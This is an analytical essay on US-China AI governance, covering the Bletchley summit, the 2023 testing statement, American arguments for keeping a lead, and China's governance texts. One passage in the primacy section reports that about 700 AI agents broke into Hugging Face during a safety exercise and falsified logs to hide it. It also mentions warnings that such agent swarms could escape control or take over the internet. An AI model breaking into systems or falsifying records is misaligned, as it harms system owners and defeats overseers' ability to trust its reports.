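
Zeng attended as a researcher and did not speak for the Chinese government. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) attendance list, last updated on 31 October, also includes Concordia AI and two Chinese companies, Alibaba and Tencent, among its 40 industry entries. Baidu, whose Ernie Bot was then China's closest equivalent to ChatGPT, is not on the list.

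Later that day the British government published the Bletchley Declaration. The official text, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), ends with a list of the countries represented rather than with signatures, although Sunak and most reporters spoke of signing. The list names 28 countries and the European Union, which is why some articles, including Henshall's, count 29 countries. New Zealand was listed as a confirmed attendee but joined the declaration only in October 2024.

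The signatories agreed that frontier models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", either through misuse or by failing to follow human intent. They were especially worried about cybersecurity and biotechnology, and they admitted that nobody fully understood the models' abilities, which made them hard to predict.

Their promises about what to do were weaker:

- They would identify shared risks and build a common scientific understanding of them.
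- Each country would develop its own policies according to the risks, and the countries would work together "as appropriate".
- They would support an international network of research on frontier AI safety.
- They would meet again in 2024.

The second promise matters most for the United States and China. The signatories acknowledged in the same passage that their approaches might differ with national circumstances and laws, so neither country had to change its rules. They asked even less of companies, choosing only to "encourage" developers to be open about how they measure and reduce dangerous capabilities.

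The declaration sets no threshold for deciding which models are too risky and provides for no inspections or penalties. It does not mention military AI, export controls or open-source models, the subjects on which the United States and China disagreed most. It also does not mention a pause in development, although a roundtable on loss of control, chaired by Singapore's communications minister Josephine Teo, had discussed one that afternoon. The roundtable's summary lists a pause in "some aspects of frontier AI development" as a possible near-term step.

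Some of the declaration's wording fitted what the Chinese delegation was asking for. According to Xinhua, the delegation wanted better representation for developing countries and help in closing the AI capacity gap between rich and poor countries. The signatories promised to work "in an inclusive manner", supported help for developing countries and referred several times to existing international forums. This language helps to explain why China could agree without giving anything up, but it doesn't prove that China won a concession, because other governments at the summit wanted it too.

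The declaration reaches only talks, the first of the four degrees of joint governance. The research network might have led to shared standards, but the governments that wanted to start work on standards did so the next day in a smaller group.

### 2 November: the agreement on testing

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) programme, published on 16 October, lists two parallel meetings for the second day. Sunak would bring together a small group of governments, companies and experts, while the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, would reconvene her "international counterparts" to agree on next steps.

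Sunak's group produced a statement on testing new models. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the European Union, the seven G7 countries, Australia, Singapore and South Korea as its backers. Ten companies took part, among them OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. The document lists neither the Chinese government nor any Chinese company.

Until then only the developers had tested the safety of frontier models, and Sunak had said in October that companies should not go on marking their own homework. The governments now accepted a role in ensuring that people outside the company also test each frontier model developed in their country, before and after its release. Testers were to look for abilities that could threaten national security or public safety, or seriously harm society. The governments also planned to exchange staff, work towards common testing methods and, if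 they could do so safely, share results with other countries where a company would release the model.

They would do this with "other governments with aligned interests and relevant capabilities". There is little official explanation for China's absence beyond that phrase. China would easily have met the technical requirement of relevant capabilities, but the requirement of aligned interests is political.

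Sunak called the result a "landmark agreement" in his closing speech (*Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023). It was a change of direction, since governments had not claimed this role before. But the text is a chairman's statement of what participants "recognised" and what they "plan to" do. No company promised to hold back a model that failed a test, and no government gained the power to stop a release.

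On the second day, Sunak also announced that every country at the summit, including China, had agreed to nominate experts for a report on the science of AI safety, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. He modelled the idea on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose reports give governments an agreed summary of the evidence. This agreement led to the International AI Safety Report.

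### Did Wu attend the second day?

Wu took part in no public event on 2 November. He was not in the official photograph or the handshakes, and journalists assumed that Britain had left him out. One asked Sunak at a news conference why Britain had excluded China from the final day. Sunak avoided the question and said he had got the outcome he wanted, with China engaged.

On 3 November, the Chinese science ministry gave a different account, telling Reuters that Wu had been present on the Thursday (*China Took Part in Leaders' AI Meeting*, 2023). The ministry would not explain why he was absent from the public events, and referred reporters to the British government. A British spokesperson declined to comment on individual countries.

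Other evidence suggests that China's participation was restricted. Oliver Dowden, the deputy prime minister, told Bloomberg TV on the first day that like-minded countries would work together in some sessions, and that "it might not be appropriate for China to join". An opinion article in the South China Morning Post reported that Chinese officials were at Bletchley on both days but were not invited to a public meeting on the safety and security risks of AI. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2023) reported that Wu was leading a delegation to the two-day summit, but it published the report on the first day, so the report cannot show where he was on the second.

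These accounts may not contradict each other. Reuters described a single senior meeting on the Thursday, chaired by Sunak, but the programme shows two at the same time. If Wu went to Donelan's session, the Chinese ministry was right that he attended a ministerial meeting, and Dowden was right that China would not join the like-minded countries in theirs. Donelan's session would also have suited Wu's rank, since the programme describes her guests as her counterparts, while Sunak's meeting included Harris and Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Reuters suggested that protocol might have played a part, because Wu was junior to the others. But Wu's presence at Donelan's session is an inference from the timetable, and neither government has confirmed which meeting he attended.

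It is also unclear whether China turned down the testing statement or never had the chance to back it. Reuters reported that the Chinese ministry declined to say why China "did not agree to the proposal", which implies that someone had put the proposal to it. Dowden's remark suggests that nobody had. This matters for later talks because China may refuse joint testing again if it has already refused once, but might have agreed if it was never asked.

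The table separates what the documents establish from what remains in dispute.

| Part of the summit | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Opening session, 1 November | Raimondo spoke | Wu spoke |
| Bletchley Declaration | Listed | Listed |
| Agreement to produce a science report | Took part | Took part |
| Sunak's meeting, 2 November | Harris attended | Unconfirmed; absent from the photograph |
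| Statement on testing models | Listed | Not listed |

### A breakthrough, a courtesy or two levels of cooperation

Sunak was sure that the summit was a breakthrough. In his closing speech, he said that some people had told him not to invite China and others had told him he would never get an agreement with it, and that "both were wrong". Věra Jourová, a vice president of the European Commission, thought China's attendance was important because "for the really big global catastrophic risks, we need to have China on board". Tang quotes her in China's Science and Technology Daily, a newspaper that belongs to Wu's ministry, which had good reason to present the visit as a success.

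The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that concern about catastrophic risks had grown in the Chinese AI community since Bletchley, and that China's leaders were repeatedly praising the summit's role. A later Carnegie study (2025) treats senior Chinese figures' attendance at Bletchley as one step towards CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the British and American safety institutes.

The summit only partly explains this concern, which the later Carnegie study traces to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s. On 26 October, before the summit, Andrew Yao, one of China's most famous computer scientists, and several other Chinese academics joined Western colleagues in a paper calling for tighter regulation of advanced AI. Drexel suspected that they had cleared it with officials first. The summit gave these scientists an international platform, and their government signed a text there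 that mentions catastrophic harm. Both probably helped them at home.

Drexel told Henshall that people "really miss the forest for the trees" if they think the summit brought the United States and China together on AI. He thought the United States had declared something close to economic war on China with the chip rules, which it had just tightened. He also said American diplomats commonly complain that when they try to separate shared problems such as climate change, space debris and biological risks from the wider rivalry, China uses those problems as leverage. He thought Chinese officials might join talks on AI safety to gain time for their own developers or, if they decided that they could not catch up, push for strict international rules to slow American developers.

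The declaration's text partly supports Drexel, because a government that intended to do nothing could have signed it. Ivana Bartoletti, the chief privacy officer of the Indian technology company Wipro, welcomed its aims but hoped for "real teeth" by the next summit. Still, the Chinese government had a good excuse to stay away after 17 October and sent Wu, a vice minister, anyway, which shows that it valued taking part. Wu's presence doesn't show whether the government took part for the sake of safety or to promote its own Initiative, which the delegation did at Bletchley, according to Xinhua.

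A third reading is that the summit worked on two levels, with rivals agreeing on principles and science while allies worked together on testing. Roberts had argued for something similar in the RUSI collection before the summit, saying that allied forums suited most questions about AI rules but that talks on frontier risks should include China. Trager argued more generally that rivals do not need good relations to cooperate on a common interest. His example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported during the Cold War.

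This reading fits the documents best. Twenty-eight countries agreed on the dangers, but only ten of them agreed on tests. It also explains why Britain could, in the same week, call China's presence essential and its absence from a session appropriate. Seventeen other countries that agreed to the declaration were also missing from the testing statement, including India, Brazil and Israel, so the division was not only between China and the West. The European Union did represent three of the 17. British officials seem to have wanted a small group of close partners that could do the work, and China was the most important country outside it.

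The arrangement covered only models developed in the participating countries, so it left out every Chinese one. Just before the summit, Berry had warned of a similar outcome, in which China would use one method of ensuring safety and other countries another. The gap mattered little in 2023, when ChatGPT sometimes beat Ernie Bot even on prompts in Chinese, according to Jeffrey Ding of George Washington University. It matters more now that the best Chinese models are about half a year behind the frontier and many are open-weight. The British and American institutes can test an open-weight model once it is public, as they did with Kimi K3, but by then it is too late to withdraw it.

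## The view that the United States should stay ahead and negotiate only from its lead

Many American politicians and officials think the United States should protect its lead in AI first and negotiate with China second. Some would discuss shared dangers with Beijing and others would rather not talk at all, but both groups reject any deal that would slow American companies while Chinese ones catch up. Of the four degrees of joint governance, most of these politicians and officials accept talks and warnings about incidents but oppose binding limits on development.

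### The case for staying ahead

The argument has four premises:

- Advanced AI will decide which countries have the most military and economic power.
- A Chinese lead would be worse for other countries than an American one.
- The leading country can set the standards that others use, and can afford to spend time on safety.
- Talks that slow the leader or share its knowledge help the country that is behind.

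Trump has repeatedly said that the nation that leads in AI "wins", according to the Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026). The best reason to expect a winner is recursive self-improvement, in which companies use their strongest models to train the next ones. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are beginning to do this, and that researchers believe the first company to master it could pull too far ahead for anyone to catch. If AI made research ten times as fast, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

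In Paris in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance argued against relying on Chinese technology, though he did not name China. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he said that authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it for surveillance, military intelligence and propaganda. He pointed to cheap, subsidised cameras and 5G equipment, and warned that working with such regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The worry about surveillance has some basis. Sihao Huang, an Oxford researcher, told Henshall in 2023 that China did cutting-edge research in computer vision and used it for domestic surveillance.

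Bessent expects the country that leads in AI to write the rules for it. In May 2026 he said that the United States would put its own best practices and values into AI and "then roll those out to the world", Lawder of Reuters reported. American officials hope to spread them through trade more than treaties, because countries that buy the AI Action Plan's export packages also get American technical standards. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes an executive order on AI exports with this aim. A lead could also allow more caution, since a developer six months ahead can use some of that time for testing and still be first.

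David Sacks, the Trump adviser, defended the last premise in September 2026 by comparing AI with nuclear weapons. During the Cold War, the United States could check what the Soviet Union was doing. With China and AI, he said, "we don't have trust and we can't verify". A limit that Chinese developers could secretly break would restrain only the Americans. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, had a different fear, telling Semafor that talks would probably involve the theft of intellectual property.

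### Three versions: refusal, strength and guardrails

The strictest version of this view is to refuse cooperation altogether. A week before the September 2026 summit, Trump's team was still divided over whether to negotiate with China at all, according to the Los Angeles Times. Refusing to negotiate avoids any concessions, but few prominent people openly defend this position. Even Sacks, who argued against a slowdown, was not arguing against all talks.

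Bessent's version, which became the administration's policy, is to talk from strength. *US can hold AI talks with China* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that Bessent doubted in May that the talks would be happening if China had the lead. He gave them the narrow purpose of keeping powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as criminals and terrorists. Both governments fear these groups and can discuss them without limiting their own development. By November, Bessent also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release, though he warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

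Biden's officials combined the pursuit of a lead with safety rules and diplomacy. They wanted as large a lead in chips as possible, but they also signed the Bletchley Declaration, met Chinese officials in Geneva and made American developers report their safety tests. In an October 2024 national security memorandum, Biden directed agencies to keep the country ahead in developing safe AI, to use AI for national security and to help build international rules. His administration also sponsored the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which passed by consensus in March 2024. James Kariuki, Britain's deputy ambassador to the UN, praised this work in a speech titled *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*.

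Biden's and Bessent's versions of this view differ mainly over how much the United States should regulate its own companies. Biden's officials thought the country could regulate its developers and still lead, whereas Trump's have usually treated regulation as a handicap. The difference shrank in the summer of 2026, when the Trump administration began to support a loose federal framework for releasing the most advanced models.

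### American statements against international regulation

Vance spoke on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit, the third in the series that began at Bletchley Park. He said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, which was "the title of the conference a couple of years ago". He promised that American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", stay free of ideological bias and create jobs for American workers. Excessive regulation, he said, could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He argued that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by building power plants and chip factories. He also advised politicians to be suspicious when the biggest companies ask for safety rules, because such rules can protect those companies from competitors.

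Much of this was a rebuke to Europe, and Adamson and Madhani (2025) of the Associated Press saw in it a widening "three-way rift" over the future of AI. Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025), while China signed it. He still asked for international rules, but ones that would encourage the development of AI instead of strangling it.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025 that "we totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" of AI, according to the UN transcript. He argued that broad regulation encourages centralisation, and with it the danger that someone will use AI for "tyranny and conquest". He listed "so-called existential risk" among the "ideological fixations" that endanger progress. AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*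 (2026) reports that he repeated the rejection of global governance at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026.

Trump took the same position in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, before the leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC). He said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of SI and would not allow it, according to Anews' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). He called his country the world leader in the technology, which he described as "almost completely good" but with some bad elements that needed careful management. However, EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry, Trump called for cooperation on super intelligence when he met Xi.

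Trump can consistently hold both positions. In a world body, the United States is one of 193 governments and may face rules it did not write, while in talks with Beijing it can veto anything. The American statements therefore rule out a global regulator but not a deal with China. After Kratsios's speech, Axios (2025) noted that this policy could leave the United States outside the global agreements for dealing with an AI disaster if one occurs.

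### The argument that China links unrelated issues

Bill Drexel heard American diplomats complain that China "chronically subordinates" shared problems to its wider contest with the United States, and several cases support their complaint. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, the Chinese government suspended climate talks and cooperation against drug trafficking with the United States and cancelled talks between military commanders. In July 2024, it halted talks on nuclear arms control because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

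If China treated AI the same way, an incident channel might go unanswered in a crisis, when the governments would need it most. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Triolo, who is more hopeful about AI, told VOA that an incident channel could remain useful at times of high tension, although its survival would depend on how the governments protected sensitive information.

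Some evidence goes against Drexel's argument. Climate talks resumed within a year, and the military and drug talks resumed after Biden and Xi met in Woodside in November 2023. Chinese officials went to Bletchley Park despite the new chip rules. American leaders link issues too. In *Xi Comes to Washington*, Harding (2026) notes with disapproval that Trump has called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip" with China.

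These cases show that China may abandon cooperation on a shared danger for unrelated reasons, so the United States would be unwise to rely on such cooperation as its only protection. The cooperation could still be useful while it lasts.

### How much a lead can buy

Andrew Harding, an analyst at the conservative think tank the Heritage Foundation, wrote before the September summit that Trump should preserve American leverage instead of trading it for temporary calm. He opposed sending China more advanced chips and doubted that guardrails would change Chinese behaviour if nobody could verify or enforce them. He wanted to judge the summit by whether China had kept its earlier promises, and noted that its purchases of American soybeans, agreed in May, had only recently picked up.

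Harding also cites an estimate that the United States has 24 to 36 months to prepare for a Chinese AI industry that is no longer short of compute. He takes this as a reason to guard the lead. It could also be a reason to bargain soon, because the United States will have less leverage once its lead shrinks.

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thought the limited results of the September summit might already be close to the most the relationship allowed. He said the United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, and this complicates any talks on cooperation. He still thought dialogue could build confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

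McGuire's assessment complicates Bessent's argument, because the lead may be large enough to bring China into negotiations, as Bessent believes, but too small to win much from them. A larger lead might make Chinese leaders more willing to accept limits, but it would also give American leaders less reason to accept them. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Negotiating from a lead is therefore more likely to produce agreements that require little of the leading country, such as an incident channel, than limits on development.

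### Objections and replies

A lead of months may not leave enough time for safety work. A safety problem that took a year to solve would take longer than a half-year lead allows. American companies are also racing one another, and a company that paused alone could lose its place to an American rival long before a Chinese one caught up.

Supporters of primacy can reply that a short lead is still better than none, and that a federal law could let all American developers slow down together. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI called for collaboration to "pace the frontier", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). But a lead allows for caution only if the government is willing to give up some of it, and Trump rejected a slowdown, citing the race with China. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was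 a strong and smart president.

Critics also say that racing creates the danger. If each government expects the other to keep racing, each has a reason to cut testing short, and both may end up with systems less safe than either wanted. Analysts warned in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that the two countries risked driving humanity "off a cliff". Sacks answers that China has already rejected slowing down. This is a good argument against a unilateral American pause, but his case against a joint slowdown has to rely on his claim that nobody could verify it.

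Being ahead doesn't prevent accidents either. In the summer of 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done. Amodei wrote in September that within six to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Chinese developers could have a similar accident when their models reach the same level, and an American lead would not protect anyone from it. Bessent can accept this point as a reason to have an incident channel, but people who would refuse to talk at all would find it much harder to answer.

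Other countries may not prefer an American lead. At the Security Council meeting where Kratsios spoke, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, said that "attempts to monopolize strategic advantage will fail". Pakistan is close to China, but Sierra Leone's foreign minister also objected to a few countries and companies having so much power over everyone else. Defenders of that lead can answer that American courts, elections and newspapers restrain the government in ways that Chinese institutions don't, but those restraints mostly protect Americans. Foreigners who depend on American models can't vote in American elections, and in mid-2026 the Commerce Department tried to cut off their access to one of those models.

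Whether talks help the follower depends on what officials share. A warning that an agent has escaped reveals little about how to build one. Testing methods are riskier to share, because a developer can also use a good test of hacking ability to learn which skills to train. Bessent expects to exchange such methods, so the administration evidently thinks some sharing is worth the risk.

### The factual claims on which the view depends

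- The leader can stay ahead long enough for the lead to matter. So far, Chinese developers have kept catching up with earlier American models. Recursive self-improvement could break that pattern, but it had not done so by December 2026.
- American leaders would use a lead to make AI safer. The evidence is mixed, because the administration now supports a framework for releasing frontier models but Trump has refused to slow their development.
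- China negotiates because it is behind. Nobody can test this directly, since China has never been ahead.
- The United States could not detect Chinese cheating. This matters a great deal for limits on training, and much less for an incident channel, which either government can use without inspecting the other's data centres.
- The Chinese government would use a lead in ways that are worse for other countries. Its surveillance at home is evidence for this, but how either government would behave with a decisive advantage is a prediction.

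## The Chinese government's view: equal rights to develop AI and rules made by all states

The Chinese government holds that every country has the same right to develop AI and that all states should write the rules together, mainly through the United Nations. It rejects the idea that one country should lead in AI and negotiate with the others from that position. In its view, American chip controls are part of the problem that AI governance has to solve, and an American official who wants to discuss safety while keeping the controls is asking China to help hold back its own AI development.

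### The texts of 2023, 2025 and 2026

Xi announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), the first of China's main texts, two weeks before the Bletchley summit. Within days, China's UN mission had passed it to the Secretary-General (*Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, China's Permanent Mission to the UN, 2023). The central one of its eleven recommendations is that every country should have the same right to develop and use AI, regardless of the country's size, power or "social system". The phrase "social system" means that one-party states would have the same right as democracies. The Initiative also supports testing AI according to its risks, keeping it under human control, and holding discussions at the UN about an international institution to govern it.

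The second text, the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, came out on 26 July, three days after Trump's *Winning the Race*. Most of its 13 points concern development, including data centres, energy and the use of AI in industry. The plan makes the UN the "main channel" for digital governance and gives international standards bodies a role in technical rules. One point covers safety and proposes risk assessments, emergency responses and shared information about threats. Another encourages leading countries to set up ways of recognising each other's safety assessments.

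The Action Plan has less authority than its title suggests. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) points out that it was issued in the name of the World AI Conference, an annual event in Shanghai, rather than directly by the central government. The plan also did not name any agency to carry out its proposals.

Xi spoke at that conference for the first time on 17 July 2026, as WAICO was starting work. In *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System*, Xi (2026) promised 5,000 training places over five years for developing countries and an AI weather-warning system for 30 of those countries. He said the world should avoid a "new historical injustice" in AI.

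### How the claims fit together

A country without chips or engineers can make little use of a right to develop AI, so Chinese officials demand help as well as the right itself. At the UN in September 2025, Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu asked for "equal participation, equal decision-making and equal benefits" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting*, 2025).

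The UN suits this position because most of its members are developing countries. Working through the UN also protects China, because the Initiative favours "consensus-based decision-making", which would let any large state block a rule it disliked, much as bilateral talks give the United States a veto. Yet China negotiates directly with the United States as one of "two leading AI powers", and the other 191 UN members hear the results afterwards.

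The Chinese government regards most technology barriers as illegitimate. It opposes "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures" in the Initiative, and Xi objected in Shanghai to "overstretching the national security concept". Every government, including China's, makes some exceptions for security, so the disagreement is about how far they should go. Caixin's *Business Brief (Aug. 20)* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the foreign ministry also objected to American pressure on other countries to choose between the two AI industries.

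Chinese leaders also insist that neither development nor security should be given up for the other. Their position is hard to interpret because *anquan*, the Chinese word for security, means both safety from accidents and security against enemies. In the bilingual text of Xi's speech, the translators rendered it as "security" in one place and "safety and security" in another.

Chinese officials have also long called for human control of AI. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes Zhang Jun, then China's UN ambassador, who told the Security Council in July 2023 that people must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In March 2026 a Chinese defence ministry spokesman said that all relevant weapons must remain under human control. He was responding to reports that the Pentagon wanted unrestricted use of American companies' AI, according to Xinhua's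 *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

The texts allow for talks, warnings and shared standards, which are three of the four degrees of joint governance. None of them limits how large or capable a model may become.

Even the first three are hard to separate from chips. In KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute says an obvious question for Beijing is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States wants it while restricting China's access to compute. Xi made a similar point to Trump in September. According to the Chinese account in Stan (2026), *‘Always under human control’*, he said the two countries should "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other".

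Bill Drexel's complaint that China links unrelated issues is weaker for chips and AI talks than for Taiwan and climate talks. Access to chips determines who can build frontier models, so a Chinese negotiator has good reason to bring them up in talks about those models.

### What Xi added in July 2026

Xi's public warnings about AI became stronger in the summer of 2026. On 8 July he told China's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (2026), a briefing by the consultancy Trivium China, describes this as a shift from "might go wrong" to "is going wrong". In Shanghai on 17 July, Xi said governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and asked them to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI.

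This was Xi's first known reference to losing control of AI in particular, according to Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of specialists' comments on the speech. In January he had raised the danger of losing control at a closed Politburo meeting, but he was talking about future technologies in general.

"Inherent" risks (*neisheng*, arising from within) come from the technology itself, for example from a model whose behaviour its developers cannot explain. "Secondary" risks (*yansheng*, derived) come from its use and its effects on society. Two bodies under the Cyberspace Administration of China had already used similar categories in a 2025 safety framework. The framework is not binding, but the Carnegie Endowment considers it useful evidence of how Chinese policymakers think about risk and a possible preview of future standards.

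Xi proposed laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses to deal with the risks of AI. In the next sentence he objected to countries that put their own security above that of others, which was a complaint about the United States.

### What did Xi mean by loss of control?

MIRI, an American research institute that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, interprets Xi's words as a warning that AI could escape human control. It has a strong interest in finding a willing partner in Beijing. MIRI quotes Xi accurately, but the phrase is part of one sentence in a speech mostly about growth, aid and cooperation.

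Arcesati is more cautious. She thinks "loss of control" probably refers to AI systems going wrong, and "inherent" may refer to flaws in how developers design models. But she doubts that this shows concern about misalignment, in which a system pursues goals its developers did not intend. The day before the speech, the Communist Party's top theory journal published an essay that described human control more broadly, to include preserving human judgment and power. Arcesati adds that in Chinese policy, "control" can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

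There is good evidence that political control is part of the concern. KPBS reports that in September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, wrote that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten "our political, institutional, and ideological security". Chen also feared that foreign organisations could use AI to find weaknesses in China's critical infrastructure and attack it. American officials have the same fear about their own infrastructure, but they have no reason to help protect the Communist Party's ideology.

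A third possibility is that officials want to stop valuable know-how from leaving China. Arcesati could not tell whether the reported discussions about restricting Chinese open models came from this worry or from fear of misaligned systems.

Xiaomeng Lu of the Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, instead links the change to China's progress in AI. While Chinese models were far behind, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem. Now that the models are close to the frontier, a government that wants to lead has to show that it takes the dangers seriously. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Sheehan, 2024) had already found that safety was becoming a higher priority for Beijing but remained linked to geopolitical competition.

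Documents from lower-level bodies are more informative than further study of Xi's wording. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that, before the speech, a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that advanced AI could escape control but ranked this as a medium-to-low priority because it was unlikely soon. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report on AI agents from a major standards body, which deals mostly with near-term problems such as leaked data and unauthorised use of tools but includes ways for people to intervene. By September 2026, China's AI regulator was flagging loss of control and the misuse of AI in biology, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

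So loss of control is probably one of many official worries, but not a top one. That would be reason enough to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, since a government can want a warning about an escaped agent without believing in misalignment. But the government would have to be more worried to make major concessions in an agreement whose only purpose was to prevent such an escape.

### Scientists, institutes, companies and the foreign ministry

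Some prominent Chinese experts go much further than their government in calling for AI safety rules. In July 2025 Andrew Yao, Xue Lan of Tsinghua University and the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying signed the Shanghai Consensus, as did Western scientists including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. The signatories warned that future systems might deceive people and escape their control. They wanted frontier developers to provide assurances of safety, and governments to agree on "red lines", meaning kinds of behaviour that no AI system may show, and on ways to check compliance. The government's three texts contain no such red lines.

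Yi Zeng, who chaired a roundtable at Bletchley, has signed an open letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments. In 2023 he told the UN Security Council that AI might cause human extinction.

At least one expert with similar concerns, the former university president Zheng Nanning, has briefed the Politburo on AI. Three months after that briefing, in July 2025, he said in Shanghai that AI in charge of its own training could develop beyond what people can predict or control. He may have said something milder to the Politburo, whose sessions are closed. The Carnegie Endowment thinks the experts behind CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, are genuinely worried about catastrophe and may be influencing China's leaders.

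University institutes tend to favour managing risks jointly over stopping development. In *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理*, a Tsinghua report on AI in China and the United States, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) write that the two governments should not neglect AI safety as a topic for cooperation. Their centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks since October 2019.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reach a similar view in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). They think conditions for comprehensive cooperation are poor, but that both countries want to keep terrorists and criminals from using powerful models. This is close to Bessent's agenda. But the researchers also call chips the most practical and "readily verifiable" test of both sides' sincerity, which Bessent would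 be less likely to accept.

Chinese companies mostly want to keep their models open, for commercial reasons. But Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, argues that the high cost of training frontier models makes closed ones more tempting, and that powerful open models are riskier to release. Twenty-two companies had signed voluntary safety commitments by July 2025, according to Concordia AI, but the text did not define which frontier risks it covered. A co-founder of the start-up Stepfun also signed the Shanghai Consensus. By autumn 2026, Concordia AI had reported the staged release of one Chinese model, GLM-5.3, and measures to curb Kimi's use in cyberattacks.

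The foreign ministry's reply to Amodei on 14 September 2026 is the clearest official response to calls for a slowdown. Amodei had argued in an essay that a worldwide slowdown would require Chinese cooperation, and that the United States should keep its lead by continuing to restrict chips. The ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

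David Sacks says one reason the United States should not slow down is that China refuses to. Guo's reply is weak evidence of such a refusal, because he was responding to a proposal that would have kept China behind while everyone slowed down. It is unknown how the ministry would answer an offer of equal limits. Chinese officials have criticised the race before. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang told the World Economic Forum in January 2025 that "reckless competition" among countries would lead to an obvious danger that they were ignoring.

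### Poorer countries and China's own interests

China presents itself as a developing country that speaks for other developing countries, but it is also the world's second AI power and wants customers for its technology. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, finds China's claim to belong to the developing world increasingly strained. Schaefer sees a "once-in-a-generation opportunity" for China to make other countries dependent on its technology. *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* (2026), published in The Strategist by an Australian think tank, calls Beijing's efforts "largely self-serving".

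The aid is modest. If China spread its 5,000 training places evenly over about 130 developing countries, each would get seven or eight a year, which is enough to help a small ministry but not to create an AI industry.

Chinese officials have answered such criticism mainly by repeating their promises. When a reporter asked about The Economist's charge that Chinese open-source AI was a trap, foreign ministry spokesperson Lin Jian replied that China opposed technological blockades and wanted developing countries to benefit (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026). In September his colleague Mao Ning said that China "never pulls up the ladder" and cited its affordable equipment and shared expertise (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on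 September 9, 2026*, 2026).

A better reply than either of these is that countries can keep using an open-weight model they have downloaded whatever Beijing decides, whereas an American company can cut off access to a closed model at any time. This limits the dependence but doesn't remove it. The Fudan researchers themselves expect Chinese tools and cloud services to spread along with the models.

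The offer can be self-interested and still have value to those who receive it. Costigan thinks promises of inclusion matter more in countries without frontier labs, which make up most of the world, than they do in Washington.

### Openness and China's own export controls

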